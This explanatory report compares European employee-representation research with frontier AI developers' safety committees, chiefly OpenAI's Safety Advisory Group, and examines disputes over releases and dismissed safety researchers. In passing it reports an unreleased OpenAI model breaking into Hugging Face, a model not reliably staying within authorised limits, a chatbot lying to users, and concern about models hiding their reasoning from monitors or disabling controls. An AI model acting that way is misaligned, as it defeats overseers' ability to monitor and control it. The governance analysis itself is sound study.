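It is better to count the jobs by comparing the printing company with a similar one that has no representatives. This could detect the 20 saved jobs even if nobody ever mentioned them. The Finnish study makes this kind of comparison to measure the effect of the right to representation, whether or not employees used it. It therefore includes companies where managers treated staff better in the hope that employees would not claim their seats.

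This is also why we cannot double the Finnish results, even though the law led only about half the companies just above the threshold to set up a body. Doubling them would assume that the law had no effect on the other half. Harju and colleagues warn against this because the threat of representation may have changed how those companies behaved.

Influence can spread to other companies as well. If a small company copies its larger competitor and starts consulting staff, the difference between the two shrinks and the law seems to have achieved less. Jäger, Noy and Schoefer tried to avoid this problem by comparing whole countries. They studied ten reforms in 14 European countries between 1960 and 2019, and compared each country with a weighted mix of others that had no reform at about the same time. They found no effect on wage growth, productivity or economic growth, and no fall in strikes.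 But the estimates are imprecise, and most of the reforms extended rights that employees already had. A large hidden effect is therefore unlikely, but a small one could easily have gone undetected.

### Two readings of small effects

The effects may be small because the bodies have little power. Shareholders can usually outvote employee directors, and most works councils can only give an opinion. Jäger, Noy and Schoefer add that many European companies consult their staff informally anyway, and that unions and employment law may already provide most of what a council could ask for. The last point is the least certain because, according to a Cato Institute research brief on the German reform of 1994, employee directors did not raise pay more in industries where few employees had a collective agreement.

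If consultative bodies have small effects because they are weak, stronger bodies should have larger ones. Few countries have tried stronger bodies, so the evidence is thin. In 1951, Germany gave employees half the board seats in coal, iron and steel companies, with no tie-breaking vote for shareholders. Wages then rose by 5% to 6% in iron and steel but not in mining. In other large German companies, employees hold half the seats but shareholders can break a tie. One study found that pay in these companies was 3.3% lower than in companies where employees held a third of the seats. Jobs in the half-employee companies were safer in a downturn, so employees may have accepted lower pay in return.

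The other explanation is that these bodies solve problems without much cost or open conflict. A council that persuades management to retrain 20 people instead of dismissing them will not produce a strike, a court case or a fall in profits. Companies also do not seem to find representation very costly. If they did, many would stay just below the size at which the law applies, but researchers have found no such clustering in Finland, Norway or Germany.

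Finnish employees in companies without employee representation most often said that their employer had opposed it. Managers who praise representation in surveys may be the ones who chose to work with it, or they may not want to sound hostile to their staff.

The better explanation depends on the decision. The bodies seem to have little power over strategy, as Finnish representatives say themselves. There is better evidence that their advice can reduce job losses, since fewer employees lost their jobs in the Finnish companies and productivity did not fall. Managers who want to save money may not mind whether they cut jobs or hours, so they can accept the representatives' suggestion and still meet their goal.

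## Where do safety committees sit in an AI developer's release decision?

Finnish employee representatives had little say over what their companies produced. An AI developer makes the same kind of decision when it releases a new model, but its safety committee has an advantage over the Finnish representatives. Under the company's own rules, the committee receives the evidence before an important launch and is asked for its recommendation, and company leaders then decide.

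OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, sets out its rules in the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a company policy whose latest published version dates from 15 April 2025. The policy covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It would not normally cover a chatbot that gives thousands of customers bad tax advice. OpenAI has other safeguards for lesser harms. A committee called the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) oversees the framework.

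### Which models need a review

OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous ability and sets two thresholds for each. A model that reaches the High threshold must have adequate safeguards before release. At the Critical threshold, OpenAI must also safeguard the model during development, and it must stop development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
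| Biology and chemistry | The model can help a person with basic training create a known biological or chemical threat | The model can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can produce a biological threat without human help if connected to laboratory equipment |
| Cybersecurity | The model can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or find and exploit useful security flaws | The model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal |
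| AI self-improvement | The model helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | The model can automate AI research completely, or makes progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months |

The procedure applies to any release that could plausibly reach a threshold that existing safeguards do not cover. This includes every frontier model (one of the company's most advanced) that OpenAI plans to offer to outsiders, and any much more capable agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) that only OpenAI's staff will use. A change to an old model can also count. For instance, if OpenAI let customers download a model it had previously kept on its own servers, it could no longer cut off access for a customer who misused it, and the earlier safety assessment might no longer hold.

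If a model stayed below the High threshold, a smaller version of it normally needs no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to think its abilities have grown significantly. In unclear cases, such as an update that makes a model somewhat better at chemistry, the SAG decides whether the framework applies.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) itself decides whether doubtful cases fall within its remit. This power matters because European employers have often avoided consultation by describing a plan as outside the works council's remit. But a product team that is certain its update is harmless has no reason to ask the SAG, and the framework does not describe how the SAG would otherwise find out about the update.

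### From the first test to the decision

Suppose OpenAI has trained a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and wants to sell access to it. The model goes through the following steps.

1. **Capability tests.** OpenAI runs automated tests on the model. Because the company wants to know what a determined attacker could get out of it, it uses the most powerful settings, the best available tools and a version that almost never refuses a dangerous request. Each test has a score, fixed in advance, that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. OpenAI treats the results as a minimum, since users may later find better ways to use the model.
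2. **Capabilities Report.** The SAG receives the test results in a report, together with anything that affects their interpretation. A high score might mean little, for example, if the model had seen the answers during training.
3. **First review by the SAG.** The group can find that the model has crossed a threshold or that it has not. It can also ask for a "deep dive", in which human experts try to misuse the model or an outside organisation tests it. The scores do not settle the matter by themselves, because the group has to consider all the evidence.
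4. **Safeguards Report.** If the model is dangerous enough to need safeguards, a second report sets out how it could cause severe harm and which safeguard deals with each possibility. In this case they might include training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring its use, and selling it only to customers whose identity OpenAI has checked. The report also covers how well the safeguards work, the risk that remains and the gaps in the evidence.
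5. **Recommendation by the SAG.** The group can recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them inadequate. If it finds them inadequate, it can propose better safeguards or a more limited release, perhaps to a few security companies.
6. **Decision by leadership.** The chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates, approves or rejects the recommendation and decides whether to release the model.
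7. **Possible review by the board.** The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can ask for information and review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

Many releases will go through these steps quickly. OpenAI expects most to need few new safeguards, because it can reuse those it built for earlier models. That makes sense for a slightly better version of a familiar product, but a mistake in the SAG's assessment of an early model could carry over to many later ones.

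The SAG's access to evidence matters as much as the order of the steps. The group receives test results, not just management's conclusion, and can ask for more. It can also ask outside experts for an independent opinion, such as biologists who know how hard it is to grow a particular virus. In the economists' terms, this makes its advice more than cheap talk, because a chief executive who suspects the group of being too cautious can look at the results.

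### What the SAG settles itself

The group does not decide on releases, but it has some formal authority. It rules on unclear cases and approves the threat models, which describe how a model could lead to severe harm and what it would have to be able to do. For example, if a threat model assumed that terrorists had written instructions but lacked laboratory skill, testers would concentrate on whether the AI can solve practical laboratory problems. The SAG's approval therefore affects what OpenAI tests long before anyone proposes a launch date.

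The SAG also determines whether a model has crossed a threshold, and a model rated High may not go on sale without adequate safeguards. The framework has no separate procedure for leadership to overturn the SAG's finding, but leadership makes "all final decisions", which seems broad enough to include overturning one.

When the SAG's members disagree, the Chair makes any final decision needed. The framework does not mention a vote or a quorum. If six members want more tests and the Chair does not, the Chair's view can become the SAG's recommendation. The framework does not require the Chair to tell leadership about the others' objections, though a careful Chair probably would.

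OpenAI's leaders may depend on the SAG more than these rules suggest. A chief executive who is raising money and negotiating for data centres has little time to study virology tests. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the SAG would have most of the real authority over such a technical question if its members understand the evidence and want roughly what the chief executive wants. It probably has less influence over the launch date, because the chief executive will already have a view on that.

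### Leadership's power to go ahead alone

Appendix B of the framework lets leadership decide without the SAG's participation. OpenAI clarifies that the group cannot "filibuster", a term for blocking a vote by prolonging debate.

The SAG's advice therefore does not put a release on hold. If the group asks for two more weeks of tests on the model that finds security flaws while a competitor is about to launch a similar product, leadership can still release the model the next morning. By contrast, a Dutch works council that objected to a closure could delay it by at least a month.

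The rule lets OpenAI's leadership leave the SAG out of an ordinary release, which is much broader than it needs to be to prevent indefinite delays. It is reasonable that a committee whose members are ill, travelling or unable to agree should not be able to hold up a company indefinitely, particularly if the delayed decision is to withdraw a dangerous model. But OpenAI could have set a deadline for the SAG's opinion, as French law does for employee committees, and the framework already provides a fast track for urgent risks.

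Leadership is still subject to the rest of the framework. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and this promise applies whether or not the SAG takes part. But leadership also decides whether the company has kept the promise. Appendix B makes leaders responsible for accepting any remaining risk, so they can agree with the SAG about the size of a danger and release the model anyway.

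The framework requires the SAG to give leadership its reasons, but does not require leadership to respond. In this respect, the SAG is in a weaker position than a Dutch works council, or than European works councils will be from 2029. OpenAI promises to document the SAG's decision and reasoning, so members can later show what they advised, but if the chief executive rejects their advice, they may not know why.

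OpenAI's other employees can ask for a summary of the test results and of the SAG's recommendation, except where the information is highly sensitive, and they can report a suspected breach of the framework. An engineer could therefore learn that leadership had rejected the SAG's advice. A customer probably could not, because OpenAI commits to publishing the tests it ran and its reasons for each major release, but not the SAG's recommendation.

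### Who sits on the SAG

OpenAI's leadership appoints the members and Chair of its safety committee. Members serve for one year, and leadership may reappoint them. The company wants both continuity and fresh views, which annual terms can provide. Annual terms also let leadership replace a member it finds difficult when her year ends, without having to dismiss her.

OpenAI describes its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) as a "cross-functional group of OpenAI leaders". Drawing members from different parts of the company can improve the advice, since a security manager, for example, may notice that a safeguard would fail in practice. But a member who also runs a product team might have to recommend delaying their own product, and the framework does not require them to step aside. It also reserves no seats for outsiders or for staff elected by their colleagues.

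Because leaders appoint the SAG's members, they may take its warnings more seriously than those of a group they regard as hostile, as the model of cheap talk predicts. But appointment by leaders also makes the SAG a weaker check when those leaders underestimate a danger. If the chief executive thinks a certain attack is unrealistic and appoints people who agree, the group is unlikely to warn him about it.

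Under the framework, members should also "strive" to recommend measures that are as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing the risk. For the model that finds security flaws, this would favour blocking a few kinds of request over delaying the whole release. That is sensible if the blocks work, but when the evidence is uncertain, only members who want to delay have to explain why a less disruptive measure would not be enough.

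Competitors' releases can also affect the standard. When the SAG assesses a release, it considers the risk from comparable models that other companies already offer. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without similar safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own, because a safeguard achieves less when an attacker can use a rival's model instead. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other company. This adjustment could matter more than any single release, but the framework does not state whether the SAG or leadership makes it.

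### How the procedure has changed since 2023

The SAG dates from OpenAI's first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, a month after the board dismissed and reinstated the chief executive, Sam Altman. The framework gave the technical work to a Preparedness team. According to DeepLearning.AI's article *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, the team evaluated models and the SAG reviewed its work. The chief executive appointed the SAG's members for a year at a time, and the board was at the top of the hierarchy. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws and policies, notes that a model's risk level could limit both its release and its development.

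The roles were much the same in February 2025, when OpenAI (2025) described them in a progress report for an international AI summit in Paris. OpenAI published the current version two months later, introducing the Capabilities Report and the Safeguards Report. This version dropped the "low" and "medium" risk levels, because OpenAI said they had played no part in how it carried out the work, and moved political persuasion to other policies. It also gave less priority to safety drills and more to continuous attempts to break the safeguards. OpenAI's list of changes describes the new text on governance as a clarification. The two new reports gave the SAG a more definite place in the process, but the group remained an advisory body that management appoints.

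The *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 explains how OpenAI meets its legal obligations under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. When it published the document, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework. Its definition of systemic risk includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It also covers harmful manipulation, which OpenAI left out of the Preparedness Framework in 2025. Under the newer framework, OpenAI may not release a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, and it must document why it considers a risk acceptable. Recommendations from the SAG and outside experts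 inform this justification "as available and appropriate". If those words apply to the SAG as well as to the experts, OpenAI could complete the justification without hearing from the group. That would be consistent with Appendix B, which the document cites for details of how OpenAI governs releases.

The SAG, the general counsel, the security chief and other executives may propose changes to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and the legal department oversees the process. The SAG reviews every proposed change to the *Preparedness Framework* and makes a recommendation, which leadership can again accept or reject. The group can therefore object if leadership wants to reduce its role, but it cannot prevent the change.

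### Whether a new framework is in force

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds, and that the framework mostly dated from 2023. The announcement also followed a test in which an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not been running its new monitoring on that model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

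The incident points to a weakness in any procedure that begins with a forecast. The 2025 framework can cover a model during development only if OpenAI selects it based on forecasts that it might pose a severe risk. If the forecast underestimates the risk, the SAG may have nothing to review until something goes wrong.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten framework. On 1 September, two weeks after announcing the rewrite, the company placed its Astra model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. *Path to Astra* linked to the April 2025 update as the framework OpenAI had applied, although the company wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. On 28 September, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework for documenting safety before it continues certain training runs. This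 may be part of the rewrite or a separate document.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal use and external release. A model needs a safety review before it can move to the next stage, and staff may take the results to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). Reviewing models before employees use them is better than waiting for a product launch, because a model can do damage from inside the company.

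The change to the SAG's role is harder to judge. Under the 2025 framework, the SAG receives a Capabilities Report on every covered model before release, but the later account seems to make its involvement in these reviews optional. The two could be consistent if the optional referrals concern the earlier stages and the SAG still receives every report before an external release. The later account is also a description on the company's website, which does not amend the framework. But if OpenAI writes the option into the new text, whoever runs the safety reviews will be able to decide what the SAG sees.

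### The dispute over the Preparedness team

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group depends on other staff for its evidence. In 2023 and early 2025, OpenAI described a Preparedness team that identified and measured catastrophic risks. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July.

OpenAI denies the Financial Times report. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), an article on the technology news site The Next Web, first repeated the newspaper's account and then added the company's response. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, and added that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. Constantin acknowledges that she should have asked OpenAI for comment before publication.

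The two sides agree that senior staff within existing teams are responsible for particular risks and that nobody appears to have lost a job. They disagree about whether people who work in different teams and report to one executive still form a Preparedness team. That depends partly on facts that are not public, such as whether these people meet regularly and whether anyone other than Jain works on all three risks.

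The practical question for the SAG is whether anyone still puts the evidence together. Constantin argues that no single team now sees all of it, which could be a problem because dangerous abilities can reinforce each other. OpenAI itself warns that a model that is highly skilled at hacking and can work alone for long periods might disable the controls the company relies on for every other risk. Specialists in cybersecurity and autonomous systems could each consider their own results manageable and miss the danger of the combination.

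However, specialists who work alongside the engineers may hear about a new ability sooner than a separate team would, and Jain can combine their findings if she has the time and staff. The reorganisation does not seem to break any rule. The 2025 framework does not name the Preparedness team or specify who writes the two reports, so OpenAI can change who supplies the SAG's evidence without amending the framework or consulting the group.

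### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft

Other developers have similar policies, though not always a similar committee. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compares these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It lists accountability as a common feature, meaning plans for internal and external oversight of how a company carries out its policy, but notes that each policy takes its own approach. The 2025 policies of four other large developers show how much the approaches differ. Companies often revise these documents, and Anthropic has since replaced its 2025 version, so the details may have changed.

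Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave the main role to one person instead of a committee. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025, reports on a model's abilities and safeguards went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member responsible for reducing catastrophic risk. The officer's duties included approving model releases. As written, this resembles a consent right, which the SAG does not have. Before a release, the two also had to share their decision and the feedback they had received with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of Anthropic's directors. The policy did not specify what would happen if the chief executive and the officer disagreed. It also provided for comments from other staff and outside experts, but these could come after the decision except on high-stakes questions.

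Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 relied on internal councils. When a model reached a critical level of ability, its developers had to make a safety case, a structured argument that the risk was acceptable. The model could become generally available only after "the appropriate corporate governance body" had found the case adequate. One of the framework's three examples of such a body was DeepMind's AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety Council. A council with this power does more than advise, because the release has to wait for its approval. But the framework did not specify who appointed the members, how they voted, or whether Google's chief executive could overrule them. Without these details, an outsider cannot tell whether the council would be independent of the managers who wanted the release.

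Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 gave the release decision to senior managers, who considered assessments by Meta's specialists and, where needed, outside experts. The managers were to withhold a model rated High risk and stop developing a model rated Critical until Meta had reduced the risk. The framework described no standing committee with its own members and a right to be heard. Specialists could influence the decision through their assessments, but they did not issue a collective opinion that managers would have to reject openly.

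Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, also from February 2025, was closer to OpenAI's procedure. Staff assessed a model before and after adding safeguards and prepared a recommendation for release, which had to show that the remaining risk was low or medium and that the benefits outweighed it. The executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, then made the final decision. They also had to check that the staff had made an honest attempt to discover what the model could do. The framework gave staff no way to appeal or delay a release if the executives ignored a warning.

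The table applies the four questions to the people or bodies that review a release. For the four other companies, it describes the 2025 policies.

| Company and reviewer | Who chooses its members? | Must management ask it first? | Can it delay the decision? | What happens if it disagrees? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Safety Advisory Group | Leadership, for one year at a time | Normally, for covered models, but leadership may decide without it | No | Leadership decides; the board can reverse the decision |
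| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Officer | Not specified | Yes, the officer approves releases | Apparently, by withholding approval | Not specified |
| Google DeepMind: internal councils | Not specified | Yes, when a model reaches a critical level | Yes, until it finds the safety case adequate | The release waits; the policy does not mention an appeal or an override |
| Meta: specialists who assess risk | Management | The process includes their assessments, but no committee has a right to be heard | Not by themselves | Senior managers decide |
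| Microsoft: staff who assess the model | Management | Yes, for models with potentially dangerous abilities | Not by themselves | Executives responsible for AI governance decide |

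## What happened when advisers in AI developers objected?

OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group (SAG), but the company's framework doesn't show how often they do. The evidence comes from a few disputes that former employees, journalists and a lawsuit have made public. Most involve OpenAI, and one involves Axon, an American company that makes Tasers and police body cameras and had its own AI ethics board.

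No public source seems to show what the SAG or the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) recommended in any of these cases. The oldest case predates both bodies.

### GPT-4 in India, 2022

Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI and builds OpenAI's models into its own products. The two companies had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful new models before release. Microsoft says the board's procedures date from 2021 and that GPT-4, which OpenAI launched in March 2023, was among the models that went through a review.

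The board apparently had no chance to object to the first use of GPT-4. In 2022 Microsoft tested the model on users of its Bing search engine in India without telling them. OpenAI had advised against the test, and Microsoft went ahead without the board's clearance, according to a New Yorker investigation summarised in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026).

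Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in a 2024 New York Times article republished by the NZ Herald that the board learned of the test only when reports came in that Bing was acting strangely. He had heard that the board then did nothing to stop a wider rollout. Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI director, found out about the test informally after a directors' meeting at which the chief executive, Sam Altman, had not mentioned it.

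Microsoft's spokesman Frank Shaw at first denied the story, saying in 2024 that the Indian tests had not used any OpenAI model and that a predecessor of the safety board had approved the first GPT-4 product in early 2023. After The New Yorker published its investigation in April 2026, Microsoft confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. Shaw may have had other tests in mind, because in 2023 the company told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India in late 2020.

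Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that Microsoft deployed the model before the board had evaluated it (TechCrunch, *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*). That part of the story is now well supported, but the claim that the board did nothing afterwards still rests on what Kokotajlo heard from others.

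Campbell objected to the precedent, because a company needs to know that people reliably follow its safety procedures before its models become more powerful. She did not think the model itself was very dangerous. OpenAI's lawyers got her to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company xAI. That comparison may well be right, but it does not address her point about India.

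Microsoft decided first and consulted afterwards, a bypass route that European employers have also used. The Indian case is more troubling than most because releases were supposed to require the joint board's consent. Microsoft was able to switch the model on without it, and seems to have faced no penalty for doing so.

OpenAI warned Microsoft again before the public launch of Bing's chatbot in February 2023, and Microsoft again went ahead. Users soon found that the chatbot insulted them, lied and sulked (Business Today, 2023), and Microsoft had to limit its answers. The case is unusual because it was publicly clear within weeks that the adviser had been right.

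In testimony for Musk's lawsuit, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, described a third way of bypassing the safety board. According to Futurism, she said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the board, and that she did not believe he was telling the truth. If her account is accurate, a false statement about the board's remit could have been enough to avoid a review. This incident was separate from the Indian test, and the evidence for it is her testimony alone.

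### GPT-4o, 2024

GPT-4o was the first big model that OpenAI tested under its Preparedness Framework. Members of the safety team complained that they had too little time. OpenAI's leaders had set a May 2024 launch date, which left the testers a single week.

The Washington Post reported the complaints in an article that the Sun Journal republished. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. One person told the newspaper, "We basically failed at the process."

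In this account, the Preparedness team warned the SAG beforehand that it would have limited time to analyse the results. The article does not mention what the SAG then recommended, or whether it asked for a delay.

OpenAI launched the model in May. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team working on the risks of very advanced AI, resigned within days and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI promised to allow more time in future. Its current framework does not guarantee that time, because leadership can decide without the SAG.

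The evidence for the short timetable is good, though it comes mostly from anonymous sources. Three critics described the pressure, and a representative of the Preparedness team agreed that the tests took one week and that the timing was "squeezed". The critics and the representative disagreed about whether a week was enough. The critics had expected the model to pass, and the article gives no example of a danger that the testers missed. Later summaries were harsher. Ayag, for example, reported on the news site Rappler that OpenAI had released GPT-4o without proper testing protocols.

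OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners", though it recognised that the launch had been stressful. The Preparedness representative noted that the team had rehearsed the tests for weeks and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April he had also agreed with Murati and other leaders that, if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

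The fallback plan deserves more credit than it got. A company with a safe substitute ready can follow a warning much more easily because it can still launch on time. But the plan depended on somebody finding the problem within a week and on the SAG having time to understand it. The deadline bypassed the SAG by leaving it too little time to form a useful opinion. Nothing in the account suggests that the leaders chose the date to silence the SAG, but the effect on its advice would have been the same if they had.

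### The erotic mode for ChatGPT, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI introduced its council of outside advisers in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (October 2025). The members study subjects such as adolescent development, mental health and the effects of technology on emotions. Their job is to advise the company, ask questions and help define healthy use of AI. OpenAI added, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make."

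Hours later, Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. He had not warned his staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report.

OpenAI briefed the council on the plan in January 2026, and the members unanimously opposed it. They thought users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and minors would find ways to get access. One member mentioned people who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT and warned that OpenAI could create a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the council that it meant to go ahead.

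OpenAI kept working on the feature but limited it to text, without erotic images, voice or video. In early March it postponed the launch, saying that other work was a higher priority for more users but that the feature was still coming. Later that month, a spokesperson confirmed to the Financial Times that the feature was "on hold", as Business Today (2026) reports, and the company now wanted to wait for long-term research. In September there was still no launch date and ChatGPT continued to restrict erotic requests, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a column in a Brazilian newspaper. OpenAI has therefore postponed the feature indefinitely but has not clearly ruled it out.

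It is tempting to count this as a victory for the council, but OpenAI had several other reasons to stop.

- At one point, its system for estimating age took minors for adults in about 12% of cases. With 100 million underage users a week, that could mean 12 million children and teenagers.
- Employees and investors had objected too.
- OpenAI had trouble training models to write erotica when it had previously trained them to avoid it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* (2026).
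- The company was dropping other products. It shut down its video app, Sora, in the same week, as The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) points out.

The order of events suggests that publicity may have helped. OpenAI did not change course when the council objected in January. It announced the indefinite hold in late March, after the Journal had reported the objection and the phrase "sexy suicide coach" had become public. By then, investors who had never heard of the council could ask about it. But the first postponement came before the report, and we cannot tell how much the publicity mattered.

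The events are fairly well documented, but the reasons for them are not. OpenAI has confirmed the hold, but the council's vote is known only from the Journal's reporting, and the council has not published its opinion. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* (2026) includes a reply from OpenAI about the age check, which the company says performs to industry standards and could never be completely foolproof. That is a fair point about the technology, but it does not address the council's other worry, about adults who become dependent on the chatbot.

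Management announced its plan three months before asking for advice, much as Renault did at Vilvoorde, but unlike Renault's, this plan did not go ahead.

### Axon's Taser drone, 2022

Axon's AI ethics board consisted mainly of outside experts in law, policing and technology. In 2019 it advised against putting facial recognition on police body cameras because the technology was not reliable enough, and Axon agreed.

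Three years later the board considered Axon's proposal for a small trial of a drone armed with a Taser, which police would use only where they might otherwise fire a gun. The board voted eight to four against the trial. A few weeks later, on 24 May 2022, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop Taser drones to stop mass shootings, including in schools. The plan went far beyond the trial the board had rejected, and members had pleaded with the company to hold back the announcement.

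Within days, nine members had resigned and Axon had paused the project. This is the best documented of the cases. The nine explained their decision in a signed joint statement. Smith replied publicly that he had wanted to start a debate and regretted that some members had left before the company could address their questions.

Axon heard and rejected the board's opinion on the small trial, then announced a much larger plan before the board could study it properly. The members had jobs elsewhere, so they had less to lose by resigning than OpenAI's staff would. The resignations worked because nine members left together during a national argument about guns and the police.

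### GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most powerful model. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

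OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October but shelved that release. Because management acted on the bad test results, the case fits none of the bypass routes. We do not know what the SAG advised, so the delay does not show that it persuaded leadership. The SAG may have recommended the delay, leadership may have read the results and decided by itself, or the SAG may have proposed a limited release and leadership was more cautious.

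The evidence for the decision comes mainly from the company and from newspapers with sources inside it. OpenAI had good reason to tell this story, because its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July and the company was under heavy public scrutiny. The account could still be true, and holding back a model costs money whatever the motive.

However, waiting probably hurt OpenAI less than it would have with a first product, because customers could already use GPT-6 Astra, much as they could have used the older version of GPT-4o in 2024. A harder test would be a model that failed its safety tests when OpenAI had no substitute and a competitor was about to launch.

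### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. No published account describes them as members of the SAG, but they gave advice informally by raising concerns with colleagues and executives. Their case is relevant because a safety committee depends on such people for much of its information.

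The fullest account is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times. The researchers worried about the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Safety staff can read this text for signs that a model is planning something it should not, and OpenAI used it to investigate the Hugging Face attack. But some new designs may let a model reason for longer while writing down less of its reasoning.

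In August, Balesni and others at OpenAI drafted a proposal that AI companies should agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot see. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says OpenAI allowed him to talk about it with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact when METR and Redwood investigated the attack, and he had argued internally that METR would not get enough access. Wang thought AI development was moving too fast.

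On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI opened an investigation into the leak. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had set their messages to Greenblatt on the app Signal to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them.

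The researchers then published a letter to OpenAI's board members, the SSC, the SAG and the Mission Advisory Council, Financial Express reports. They asked the company to keep working with outside safety organisations, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to protect open discussion between its researchers and outsiders. They also warned that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

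All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. Balesni called the dismissals "pretextual". In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR report, Korbak says OpenAI told him it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for reading an executive's email. She had received access to the inbox for her work and later asked IT to remove that access. She says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately.

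OpenAI says it dismissed them for multiple breaches of clear rules on handling sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. It also says its investigation found a significant breach of trust beyond what they described in their letter. A spokeswoman said that Signal was not an approved channel, but that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. The company's research leaders agreed with the letter's recommendations and said they were completing contracts with outside assessors. Later in October, OpenAI announced that it had run a pilot with researchers from METR and Redwood inside the company, although METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

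OpenAI's explanation has gaps. The spokeswoman said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the email itself, so it is unclear what Wang did wrong. The company has described "a pattern of misconduct" without giving details, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. It could have a good reason, because describing how someone mishandled secrets might reveal them. Its concern about leaks may also be genuine, since Anthropic too excluded its model designs when it agreed to give METR staff wide access to its systems that autumn.

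The use of disappearing messages also weakens the researchers' case. It is a common security precaution, as Korbak says, but it destroyed the record that might have cleared him and Balesni.

As of December 2026, neither side appears to have published evidence that settles the dispute. The dates of the dismissals and the letter are certain, but the alleged breach is not public, and no court or independent investigator is known to have made a finding. The published reply to the letter came from OpenAI's research leaders. Neither the SAG nor the SSC seems to have answered the letter in its own name.

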